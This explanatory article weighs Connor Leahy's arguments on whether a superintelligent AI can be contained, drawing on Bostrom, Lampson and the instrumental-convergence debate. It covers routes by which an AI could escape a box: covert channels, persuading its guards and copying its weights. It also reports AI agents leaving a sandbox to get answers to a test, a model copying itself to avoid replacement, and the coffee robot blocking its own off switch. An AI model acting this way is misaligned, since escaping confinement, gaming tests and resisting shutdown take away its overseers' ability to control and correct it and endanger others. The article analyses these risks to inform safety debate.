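# Can a superintelligent AI be contained? Connor Leahy's warnings and the case for and against containment

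## What do "containment" and "alignment" mean?

Containment and alignment are two approaches to keeping a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Containment limits what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals; earlier writers called it boxing or confinement. Alignment makes an AI pursue what its makers or users intend, so that it would not do harm even without such limits. Both ideas apply to today's AI systems, but the debate is mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks that matter. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that people could not keep such a system under control once they had built it, and so should not build it. Others think that good engineering could contain one, or that containment would be unnecessary if it were well aligned. Part of the dispute arises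 because people use "contained" to mean at least four different things.

Suppose a drug company asks an AI to design a medicine for high blood pressure. The AI is an agent, a model that uses tools to act over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. It reads papers, writes code, simulates how candidate molecules behave and rejects the bad ones. To contain it, the company could run it on computers with no internet connection, keep it away from the laboratory's equipment, and let its results out only as a file that a chemist opens. None of these limits depends on what the AI is trying to do. To align it, the company would have to get it to aim for a medicine that lowers blood pressure in real patients without hurting them.

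A slight error in alignment can have serious consequences. If training has rewarded the AI for high scores in the simulator, it might settle on a molecule that exploits an error in the simulator and would do nothing for a patient. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) gave a deliberately cartoonish example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which is amusing while it is weak but sticks electrodes into their facial muscles once it is superintelligent. Words like "wants" and "goal" need not imply feelings here. Bostrom advised thinking of intelligence as a process that steers the future into a particular set of outcomes, and nothing guarantees that people would like them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes the same worry that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence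 to share human goals.

An aligned AI can also make mistakes, such as proposing a molecule that fails in trials for reasons nobody foresaw.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses "containment" more broadly, for any safeguard that stops an AI from acting harmfully, including shaping its goals. The narrower use, which covers only limits on an AI's reach and effect, is more helpful because containment and alignment can fail separately. The drug company might have a well-meaning AI on an open network, or a badly misaligned one under effective limits.

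### Bostrom's two families of measures

The standard division comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party gets another to act for it but cannot fully check what the other does. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes two such problems. The familiar one is between the sponsor of an AI project and the people it employs, and the new one is between the developers and the AI itself. Bostrom argues that watching the AI behave well won't solve the new problem, because a system with bad aims could have reason to behave well while anyone is watching.

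That leaves two families of measures, which Bostrom calls capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do. The reading group's summary lists its main methods:

- Boxing cuts down the contact between the AI and the outside world. For the drug designer, this is the computer with no internet connection.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating pays, for instance through a reward that it gets only for acceptable work.
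- Stunting keeps the AI less able or less informed than it could be. The company might withhold everything except chemistry, though a strong AI may infer a lot from a little.
- Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about, with a shutdown if it crosses some line.

Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants to do. *Motivation selection method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Bostrom's four kinds: direct specification, domesticity, indirect normativity and augmentation. Direct specification means writing out the goals or rules. Domesticity means giving the AI modest ambitions, such as finishing one molecule and then stopping. Indirect normativity means specifying a method for working out what is valuable and leaving the AI to apply it. Augmentation means taking a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it smarter.

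The line between the families is somewhat blurred. An incentive scheme leaves the AI's goals alone and changes which actions serve them, so it works only if the designers have guessed those goals correctly, even though it is supposed to work whatever the AI wants. A later essay on *option control* also separates boxing from stunting. An agent's options depend on its environment and its abilities; boxing restricts the environment, and stunting restricts the abilities. Containment mostly restricts the environment. A weak AI in an open environment and a strong AI in a restricted one may have equally few options, but only the strong AI's limits depend on the restrictions holding.

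Bostrom considers capability control a short-term measure and thinks developers must eventually choose the AI's motivations, according to *Superintelligence 20*, the reading group's summary of his book. He explained why in his 2015 talk. An AI in a secure software environment may find a bug, since human hackers find them all the time. Disconnecting the cable creates an air gap, which physically separates the computer from every outside network, but the AI might still trick people nearby, as human hackers routinely do. Each extra barrier lowers the odds of escape without bringing them to zero, and a superintelligence would have a long time to look for a way out. "Sooner or later, it will out," Bostrom said, and concluded that the AI has to be safe even after it escapes, because it shares human values. A box is then a supplement, useful mainly before anyone can trust the AI's motives.

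John Danaher, who summarised the same chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, notes that Bostrom thinks developers must have either kind of measure in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards its advantage over people could be too great for anyone to impose anything on it.

*Superintelligence 13* gives another reason to doubt that boxing is enough. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and while one careful developer keeps its AI locked up, a careless one can release another. The post also says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or could help people reach a more stable situation. It quotes Brian Clegg, a reviewer of Bostrom's book, who thought Bostrom had more or less assumed that containment would fail and had not looked hard enough at basic measures such as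 cutting the power.

Clegg has a point about the argument's structure. The ranking needs two premises: that boxes eventually fail, and that people can solve alignment in time. Bostrom told the 2015 audience that he was "fairly optimistic" about alignment, though he called the technical problems quite difficult. Someone who doubts that boxes will hold but isn't optimistic about alignment would reach a conclusion much closer to Leahy's.

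### Four senses of "contained"

A company that describes an AI as contained could mean that it has limited the AI's network access, physical effects, copying or influence on people.

Network access is the most familiar of these. A strict limit is an air gap, which stops the AI from exchanging data with any computer outside its own. A looser one is a firewall that allows access only to a short list of approved sites.

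An AI without direct physical effects cannot operate machinery, whatever it is connected to. The drug designer can describe a synthesis, but it cannot start the laboratory robot or order chemicals from a supplier. Haider lists internet access and control of physical systems as examples of what capability control would remove.

Copying concerns the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy on their own machines and under their own rules. An outsider might steal the weights, or the AI might send them out. The result is much the same either way, because an uncontained copy can run elsewhere even while the original stays contained.

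Influence on people is the hardest to define. An AI contained in this sense affects nobody except through answers that someone has approved. The nearest design in the literature is the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this design and finds considerable challenges even in that narrow case.

A system can easily be contained in one of these ways and not in another. A model that its developer has published for anyone to download can run on a laptop with no network access, but its weights are still publicly available. A company may closely guard the weights of a commercial chatbot while the chatbot talks with millions of strangers every day. If the drug company cut every outside connection and still let the AI control the robots in the next room, the AI would be offline but could act on the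 physical world.

Suppose the company does everything right, with an air gap, no robots, guarded weights and a single chemist reading the results. The chemist likes one of the formulas and makes the molecule. The AI has now affected the physical world through a person who did exactly what the project was for. Bostrom said in the talk that an AI could output the blueprint for an attractive technology with a hidden side effect, and people would build it themselves. Human approval therefore protects people only to the extent that the approver understands the answer. A blood-pressure drug can be tested in animal studies and clinical trials, but it isn't clear what approval would consist of for a design that no human can follow.

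Closing this channel completely would make the AI useless, because people can't use its answers without being influenced by them. According to Haider, Bostrom describes the same dilemma, in which total isolation may sacrifice the AI's benefits but even a minimal channel gives it something to exploit.

### Why makers cannot read off what a model will do

It would help a great deal if the drug company could open up its AI and see what it was trying to achieve. This was roughly possible with older software. Bostrom describes programmers painstakingly handcrafting knowledge for expert systems, which were brittle and returned only what people had put in. That was a serious limitation, but it also meant that if a system recommended a strange molecule, an engineer could trace the recommendation back to a rule that a person had typed.

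Modern developers write a training program, which produces the model. A language model begins as a huge collection of weights set at random. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, the developers reward behaviour they like, such as a helpful answer or code that passes its tests, and the program adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the overall design, but nobody chooses the individual weights or would know how to.

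Training produces a vast file of numbers. Something in those numbers makes the drug designer prefer one molecule to another, but no single line contains that preference, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, can explain parts of what a model does. They cannot yet examine a whole model and predict what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

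Developers test how an AI behaves, but tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Bostrom asked that an AI's values match human ones in every new context it might meet, not just in familiar ones where people can easily check. A model that behaves well in ten thousand trials may have learned the intended goal, or it may have learned a different goal that produces the same behaviour in those trials.

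Much of the appeal of containment is that measures such as removing a network cable work the same way whether or not anyone understands the model. But whoever designs the containment still needs some idea of how capable the model is, and training leaves that uncertain too.

### From confining programs to testing agents

Computer scientists were studying how to confine ordinary software by 1973. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a firm running a rented payroll program on its staff records. He assumed that systems could already stop such a program from reading or changing anything it was not authorized to access. But the program might still fail to do what its owner had advertised, or leak the customer's data to its owner. Unlike bad results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement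 problem is how to make leaks impossible for any program, including one designed to leak.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a program that saves the data in a file its owner can open. Less obviously, the program could encode a little information in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, a path that was never meant to carry information.

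A confined program cannot leak information if it is forbidden to call any other program. Lampson called this rule total isolation but said it was impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The workable alternative is to confine every program that the confined one calls, except those the customer trusts, and to make the trusted ones block every channel. Lampson argued that this was possible but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. If blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can instead limit how much information gets through it.

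Lampson's three-page paper already contains much of the modern argument. A program that doesn't perform as advertised closely resembles an alignment failure, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program, which nobody can do with a file of trained weights. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program when it runs, not part of the program itself. If an AI's weights are copied to another machine, its alignment, good or bad, is copied with them, but its containment is not.

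Lampson did not consider a program that might try to persuade the people guarding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others took up that possibility in the AI-box discussions of the 2000s, asking whether a superintelligence that could communicate only through a text screen could talk a human guard into releasing it. By 2012, when the Oracle AI paper appeared, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was applying Lampson's phrase "confinement problem" to AI.

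Meanwhile, confinement became routine in ordinary computer security. Hook's university lecture *Confinement* (2007) teaches virtual machines and sandboxes as forms of isolation under Lampson's problem. A sandbox is a software environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet, and AI developers now use sandboxes to test agents. Confining an agent is harder than confining a payroll program, because testers who want to learn whether it can do a long piece of technical work have to give it tools, files and room to act, and each of these is a possible channel. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "secure evaluation infrastructure" as a separate research priority alongside assessing the risk of losing control of an AI. It was published in July 2026, the same month that agents OpenAI was testing got out of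 their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

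## What does Connor Leahy say about containment?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who used to build language models and now campaigns against superintelligence. As a teenager he hoped to cure every disease by automating science. By about 20 he was asking how anyone would control a machine that could do that, but he thought the problem would not arrive until around 2040. TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes* describes him starting up GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on his laptop at a Munich hackathon in 2019. The model could barely string sentences together, but it convinced him that the danger was close.

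Leahy built his own version of GPT-2 at 24 and co-founded EleutherAI, an online community that makes language models for anyone to download. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that aimed to make AI "boundable and corrigible", meaning its abilities would have a known limit and it would let people correct it or shut it down. He gave this up because billions were going to the big AI companies and almost nothing to safety research, he said in Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"), a German video interview from mid-2026. He then joined ControlAI, which aims to prohibit superintelligence, according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

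Leahy spent several years trying to build AI with dependable limits before he concluded that nobody should count on having it in time. His fullest early account is *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a conversation with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He makes three claims there: a much more capable opponent wins by moves its rivals cannot foresee, people won't keep an AI that capable contained anyway, and nobody can check what a trained network will do.

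*The Compendium*, a long online document from 2024 by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, says more bluntly that if companies create AIs that outsmart humanity, it is "game over", because no one knows how to keep control of them. Leahy and colleagues said they wrote it because nobody had set out the existing arguments in one place. Leahy presented it that November on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

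### Why the stronger player wins

Leahy told Greenberg that if he played chess against Magnus Carlsen, he couldn't predict Carlsen's moves, but he would know that Carlsen would win. By the same reasoning, a security team's failure to think of a way for a superintelligent AI to escape is weak evidence that there isn't one.

In chess, the weaker player's odds fall quickly as the rating gap grows. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. At 400 points below, the expected score is one point in 11 games. At 1,300 below, roughly the gap between an ordinary club player and Carlsen, it is about one point in 1,800 games.

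But those numbers come from a huge record of games, and nobody has a rating for a superintelligence playing against a security team. Chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas containment tries to make the stronger side start without its queen, and perhaps without most of its other pieces. Weak players can beat strong ones if the handicap is large enough. People disagree about whether any box is a large enough handicap for a superintelligence, and the comparison with Carlsen doesn't settle that.

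Greenberg asked for a concrete scenario. Leahy was reluctant, because critics tend to find one detail that doesn't work and then dismiss the whole class of arguments, which he called "futurist whack-a-mole". He instead offered a thought experiment about an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It has read every book, thinks ten times as fast as a person, never sleeps and has no mercy. A thousand copies of it are told to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought they would consider hacking and blackmail as readily as trading shares, and could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war.

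Greenberg tried to make this easier to judge by breaking it into steps. He asked whether a thousand von Neumanns could make a billion dollars, whether they could use the money to make another hundred thousand of themselves, and whether those could build an army of drones. Each step seemed plausible to him, and Leahy liked the method. Its weakness is that a series of plausible steps can still be unlikely to succeed as a whole. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of success, given the ones before, the chance that all five succeed is only 17%. Leahy could fairly reply that there are many such chains and that people would have to stop every one of them.

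A more serious problem is that the story doesn't involve containment. The copies apparently start with access to markets, computers and people. The story is a good reason to worry about letting such a system loose, but it doesn't show whether a thousand von Neumanns on an isolated machine could earn their first dollar.

By June 2025, when he appeared on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Leahy was putting more weight on speed and numbers. He imagined a hundred thousand copies of an AI running in parallel, each passing on whatever it learned to all the others. At a thousand times human speed, he said, an AI scientist could do two years of research in a day. Hagens objected that scientists have to go out and measure things, such as plankton in the sea. Leahy agreed that this would slow down some sciences but said software, including AI, was an exception. An AI that was good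 at AI research could therefore build a better AI, which could build a better one again, until the process reached some limit far beyond today's systems. This process, called recursive self-improvement, matters for containment because a box designed for one model might soon have to hold a much more capable successor.

In that interview, Leahy also defined superintelligence as a system more competent than all of humanity combined at every relevant task. This is unusually demanding, since most definitions compare the system only with the best individual humans. His definition makes it easier to conclude that a superintelligence can't be contained, because an AI that is better than all of humanity at computer security and persuasion will beat its guards almost by definition. The remaining questions are whether anyone can build such a system, and whether containment would work on the weaker systems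 that come before it.

### The coffee robot

In 2023 Leahy used a hypothetical robot to explain why we might not be able to just turn a superintelligent AI off, which is many people's first suggestion. Someone tells the robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the kitchen, and it stops its owner when they reach for the off button.

The robot would do this even without a will to live. Suppose it values delivered coffee at 1 and no coffee at 0. If the owner presses the button, there will be no coffee, so that future is worth 0. If the robot blocks the owner's hand, it has some chance *p* of delivering the coffee, so that future is worth *p* on average. Blocking is the better choice for the robot whenever *p* is above zero.

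The reasoning is sound, but it needs three assumptions. The robot must understand what the button does, it must be able to block the owner without much disrupting its errand, and its goal must give no weight to people's wish to stop it. Corrigibility research tries to make the third assumption false. The argument therefore applies only to capable machines with badly chosen goals.

Greenberg asked whether a really intelligent robot wouldn't understand that its owner didn't want dead cats. Leahy replied that the robot might know perfectly well what people want and not care. He said ChatGPT could already explain its makers' intentions pretty well, then disregard them when a user gave it a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round its safety training. Greenberg added that people have many competing drives, which keep any one drive from taking over. Leahy agreed, and thought people could build a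 "lazy" AI that pursued its goals less hard. But he said that nobody knew how to give machines the drives that restrain people, and that companies were training AIs to get the highest score they could.

Leahy gave a different answer when Everlast AI asked him in mid-2026 about pulling the plug. He asked where the plug on Google is, since its programs run on many servers and anyone who tried to shut the company down would face its lawyers and then its security guards. He expected the same of a superintelligence, which could copy itself around the world and would be earning its owners a fortune. This answer combines two separate obstacles. Copying depends on what the AI can do and whether anything stops it, while a company's lawyers would defend any profitable product, even one with little intelligence.

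### "People won't do that"

In 2023, Leahy was already calling the coffee robot his "old school" answer. His newer answer was that people won't press the button, and mostly won't build the box either. Looking back at Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, he found it "almost cute" that people had tried so hard to imagine the most difficult case, when the real systems were already on the internet.

His main example was AutoGPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into a simple agent. GPT-4 would propose a plan and choose a tool, such as a web search. AutoGPT would run the search and put the results into the next prompt, so that GPT-4 could choose the next step. When Leahy told it to do something impressive in science, it looked for promising fields, chose cancer research and began searching for papers on a class of compounds. By default, he had to approve each command, but users could switch to a continuous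 mode that didn't require approval. The program's example goal was to make as much money as possible.

Leahy also recalled a case from well before ChatGPT. Someone joined his group's chat server and reported, as a joke, that he had connected a downloadable language model to his computer's command line and that it was trying to install software. Hobbyists were doing this for fun, while companies' share prices depended on putting AI into as many products as possible. Greenberg added that if 90% of companies fitted a working off switch, the other 10% would still be a problem.

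These examples are convincing evidence of how people treated weak models, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a model they feared. Leahy himself didn't expect AutoGPT to be very dangerous in its 2023 form, and people who connect a harmless program to the internet might not do the same with a dangerous one.

Two events in 2026 also count against the idea that nobody will even try to contain AI. In June the US government had Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, taken off the market because of a jailbreak. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July had started out in a sandbox, so someone had tried to contain them, even though the sandbox failed.

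Leahy supported the government's power to withdraw a model but told Everlast AI that withdrawal would not be enough for a superintelligence, because one still running on a private server would already mean "game over". In 2023 he had said that people would be too careless to contain a dangerous AI. His later claim, that a superintelligence would defeat them even if they kept it private, is much stronger. It depends on the argument from chess, and evidence of careless companies can't support it.

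### A list of numbers

Leahy's third claim follows from the fact that developers train a model's weights instead of writing them. He told Greenberg that if someone gave him all the numbers in ChatGPT and asked whether the system was nice, he would "just have to shrug". When Greenberg suggested that "no idea" was an exaggeration, Leahy changed it to "basically no idea".

He has since become more pessimistic. In *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he said that if anything people were coming to understand these systems less. In 2026 he began to cite an estimate, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that we understand maybe 3% of what happens inside them. It isn't clear what this is 3% of, so it's better to treat the number as an expert's impression than as a measurement.

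He also compares AI with bridges and brains. An engineer can calculate how much wind a bridge will withstand before building it, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after training it, sometimes long after. A neuroscientist may be able to see that someone is about to move an arm, but can't read the person's thoughts.

The Everlast interviewer raised the opposite view, held by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that thousands of engineers know exactly how these systems work. Leahy compared Huang to an oil executive denying climate change, which questions Huang's motives but doesn't answer his claim. Leahy gave a better reply in the same interview when he said that researchers know many recipes for training a better AI, which is different from knowing how a particular AI solves a problem.

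An air gap doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but people still have to decide what to do with its answers. Leahy asked Greenberg to imagine that an alien from the future delivers GPT-17, and that it writes a program for you. He advised against running it. An expert might be able to check the code, but should still be careful with the work of a superintelligence. A chemist who receives a formula from an isolated drug-designing AI has the same difficulty. Conjecture proposed a solution, called cognitive emulation, that would have recorded the reasoning behind each answer in steps a person could follow.

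### From tool to adversary

By August 2026, Leahy's central claim had become that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool" but an adversary, according to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), a written summary of a video. A weapon gives its owner an advantage, so a country could have a selfish reason to build it first. Leahy argues that nobody has such a reason to build a superintelligence, because it would destroy whoever built it. A few weeks earlier, he had similarly told Everlast that your own superintelligence would shoot you in the back like any other.

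Engineers would have to plan differently for an adversary because, unlike a bridge, it might search for its builders' mistakes. A small chance of failure on each test could then become a large one over many attempts. The idea wasn't wholly new for Leahy, who had described sociopathic von Neumanns in 2023. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*, recorded around 1 July 2026, he still compared superintelligence to weapons, calling it a threat on the level of weapons of mass destruction and saying that attempts to build it should be a crime, as they are with nuclear bombs.

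The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave him a real example. It also prompted his appearance on *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?*, a September 2026 episode of TechCrunch's Equity podcast. In Ashby's account of the August video, Leahy says an OpenAI system was struggling with a test, apparently decided it would be easier to steal the answers, and left its sandbox to get them. He adds that several agents had been leaving each other notes and coordinating over days and weeks. He blames reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards results. He says it produces "crazy sociopath optimizers" that will lie and cheat to get the reward.

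METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answer key. Leahy's broader point doesn't depend on which motive they had, since they left the sandbox to pursue something their makers didn't want. The incident supports his claims that AI systems can act in ways nobody foresaw and that developers know little about their own models. It is weaker support for his claim about superintelligence, because a stronger sandbox might have held these agents.

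His view of what kind of problem this is has also changed. A machine-written profile accompanying the Everlast AI transcript quotes him as calling it "political not technical" in the interview Wright recorded on 17 July (*The Ideology Behind AI*, 2026). The profile is unreliable on dates, but the sentiment matches what he told Modern CTO that month. In that conversation he kept returning to who gets to decide whether machines replace people, and said that more than 90% of the members of Congress, staff and others he speaks to had never really heard of superintelligence.

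A problem can be political even if nobody has the technology to solve it. If the technical work will take decades and companies may need only a few years to build a superintelligence, the technology is unlikely to arrive in time, and the decision that matters is whether to let the companies go ahead.

### What he concedes

Leahy accepts that AI might eventually be controlled. In 2023 he thought the greatest physicists could work out how neural networks function in "ten years or something" if they dropped string theory and worked on that instead. In mid-2026 he told Everlast that understanding and controlling AI might take all the best scientists 50 years, and that they might still fail. A few weeks later, on Modern CTO, he said that three generations of work would "maybe" be enough. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because understanding a network is a smaller task than controlling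 a superintelligence, but he has become less hopeful.

The Everlast transcript, an English version of a German conversation, is inconsistent here. In the opening clip, Leahy says his work on GPT-2 taught him that making AI safer and more controllable is "possible", but the full passage has "impossible". Everything around it fits "impossible", so "possible" is almost certainly a mistake.

When Hagens suggested in 2025 that a superintelligence might be harmless if it were kind and wise, Leahy said this was "totally possible" and asked whether Hagens knew how to make a computer wise. His argument is therefore about an AI that people can neither control nor trust.

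In 2023, Leahy saw a use for security. He thought a company might build a useful but fragile system that was safe only if its users followed a long manual. He wanted it guarded like a state secret, so that nobody could steal it and remove its protections, while researchers used it to work out alignment. This kind of containment would protect the model weights, mainly from people, to buy time.

Leahy doesn't oppose AI in general. He told Modern CTO that it is absurd to answer a warning about superintelligence by asking whether he is against AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He compared this to asking someone who fears nuclear weapons whether they are against electricity. But he admits he can't say where dangerous AI begins. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, and says the driver should stop or crawl. This rule is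 sensible, but it leaves some doubt about which of today's general-purpose systems he can consider safe.

### How long he thinks is left

Leahy's best-known estimate is "18 months", which appears in the title of the Everlast video. The transcript website dates the interview to 1 October 2025, but that can't be right, because Leahy discusses Fable's withdrawal and the hacking ability of Mythos, another Anthropic model. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic discovered that ability in March 2026. The interview probably took place in June.

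The title also makes Leahy's estimate sound firmer than it was. Asked about the point of no return, he said it would probably be recursive self-improvement, if that was as fast as he expected, and that this was "quite possible" within 18 months. If self-improvement turned out to be slow, he said, "then it's not over yet".

| When he spoke | What he was estimating | His estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
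| June 2023 | Lethal AI agents, a slowdown, or useful but fragile systems | "The next couple of years" | Clearer Thinking, transcript |
| June 2025 | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | Plausible in a couple of years, with superintelligence soon after | The Great Simplification, transcript |
| About June 2026 | Fast recursive self-improvement | Quite possible within 18 months | Everlast AI, transcript |
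| About June 2026 | Superintelligence | Within five years, probably in the earlier half | Everlast AI, transcript |
| August 2026 | The situation becoming "catastrophic" | Two to three years | Ashby, summary only |

Leahy's two estimates from the summer of 2026 are compatible, because he thinks people would lose control well before the worst consequences arrived. Eighteen months from June is the end of 2027, and two to three years from August is 2028 or 2029. The August figure deserves less weight because it comes from someone else's summary, which may have left out his qualifications.

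Leahy's 2023 forecast was more accurate about how fast AI would improve than about when it would become an emergency. By the middle of 2025, none of the three outcomes had clearly happened. But he had predicted that AI would advance at least as much in the next two years as in the previous two, and by 2025 agents were automating programming tasks that took people hours.

Leahy has also wondered whether it is already too late. When Everlast asked what would happen if everyone stopped developing AI that day, he first put the chance that this would come too late at 30 to 40%, immediately lowered it to 10 to 20%, and ended on "maybe 10%". He was evidently guessing aloud, so none of these figures is reliable enough to analyze closely.

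### Which claims are about principle

The chess comparison and the coffee robot are claims about what would follow in principle if an AI were far more capable than its guards, or if its goal gave it a reason to resist them. How companies behave can't confirm or refute either claim. Useful evidence would come from theory, and from experiments that set stronger systems against weaker guards and measure how the results change as the capability gap or the handicap grows.

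"People won't do that" is a prediction about companies, hobbyists and governments. The evidence for it is what they connect their models to, what they spend on security and what the law requires of them. A single new law or expensive accident could make it false, even if the AI stayed the same.

The claim that nobody can check a trained network is about the current state of interpretability research. It could be true today and false in 20 years, and progress in that research is the main evidence for whether it still holds. Leahy's predictions about timing matter most here, because his case for stopping depends on superintelligence arriving before researchers can check these networks.

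## Would a more capable AI try to get out, and could it?

Leahy's chess game and coffee robot are versions of a more general argument that a sufficiently capable AI would escape from any confinement. It has four premises:

1. The AI pursues some goal.
2. Confinement gets in the way of most goals.
3. The AI can find ways out that its keepers did not foresee.
4. The keepers have to succeed every time, whereas the AI has to succeed only once.

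If all four premises are true, an AI confined for long enough will eventually get out. Critics have mostly attacked premises 1 and 2, which concern the AI's motive. Premises 3 and 4 concern its ability to escape, which depends more on how people build the box.

### Goals without desires

The "goal" in the first premise need not involve feelings. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock points out that if a program resisted interruption, that wouldn't prove that anything inside it feared death.

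Brock is right, but a chess program protects its queen without caring about it, and an AI could act to stay switched on without caring about its survival. The same reply works against the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, even if he is right when he says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which must keep maintaining itself to exist.

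The essay does more to weaken some of the evidence for a survival instinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay cites transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research, whose researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They then let it read that the company no longer shared this aim and was therefore replacing it. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a different document, Anthropic's published safety report on Claude 4, so the transcripts may not show what he had in mind.

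In the Apollo test, the model's instructions were about renewable energy, and it copied itself as a means of carrying them out. This is poor evidence of a spontaneous survival instinct, but it is much closer to what the escape argument predicts than such an instinct would be.

### Why a box gets in the way

Hinton reasoned that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro list self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement among these intermediate goals.

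Confinement limits most of these. Suppose the drug company's AI works out that ten times as much computing power, or a rival's records of failed trials, would help it find a better molecule. Both are outside its network, so it has a reason to get out, even though its only goal is to design a drug for high blood pressure.

In 2019, Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected such fears in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people link intelligence with domination because the two went together in our evolution as often violent primates. Orangutans are intelligent but live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador also argued that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

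This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines will inherit human ambition. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on natural selection, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry, himself a sceptic, acknowledges in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in an online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He put the coffee robot into a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability and reward of each outcome. A person in the model might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off that person, and its best policy is to press the button.

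LeCun had five replies:

- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very foolish people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
- Competent designers would include a way to add safeguards when they discovered a problem.
- Even the most intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person is vulnerable to a virus.
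- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, because they may retaliate.

The two sides were partly arguing from different assumptions. TurnTrout later wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that the exchange might disorient a newcomer. Let *e* be the chance that the person switches the robot off, and let *c* be the chance that pressing the button makes the errand fail, for instance through retaliation. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *e* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button, so it should press only if *e* is greater than *c*. Russell's model sets *c* at zero, so his conclusion follows, and he is right that it requires no emotions.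 But Zador is right that *c* is not zero in the real world.

LeCun's confidence in safeguards is harder to defend. As an example of fixing a bad objective, he said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

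LeCun's point about delivered coffee has merit, because a task with a clear end gives an AI less reason to gather resources than "make as much money as possible" does. But many useful tasks have no clear end. The drug-designing AI, for example, could always run one more simulation to be slightly surer of its molecule.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the whole picture of intelligence is wrong, because a person asked for coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. That is true of people, but researchers have to test trained agents to find out whether they behave the same way.

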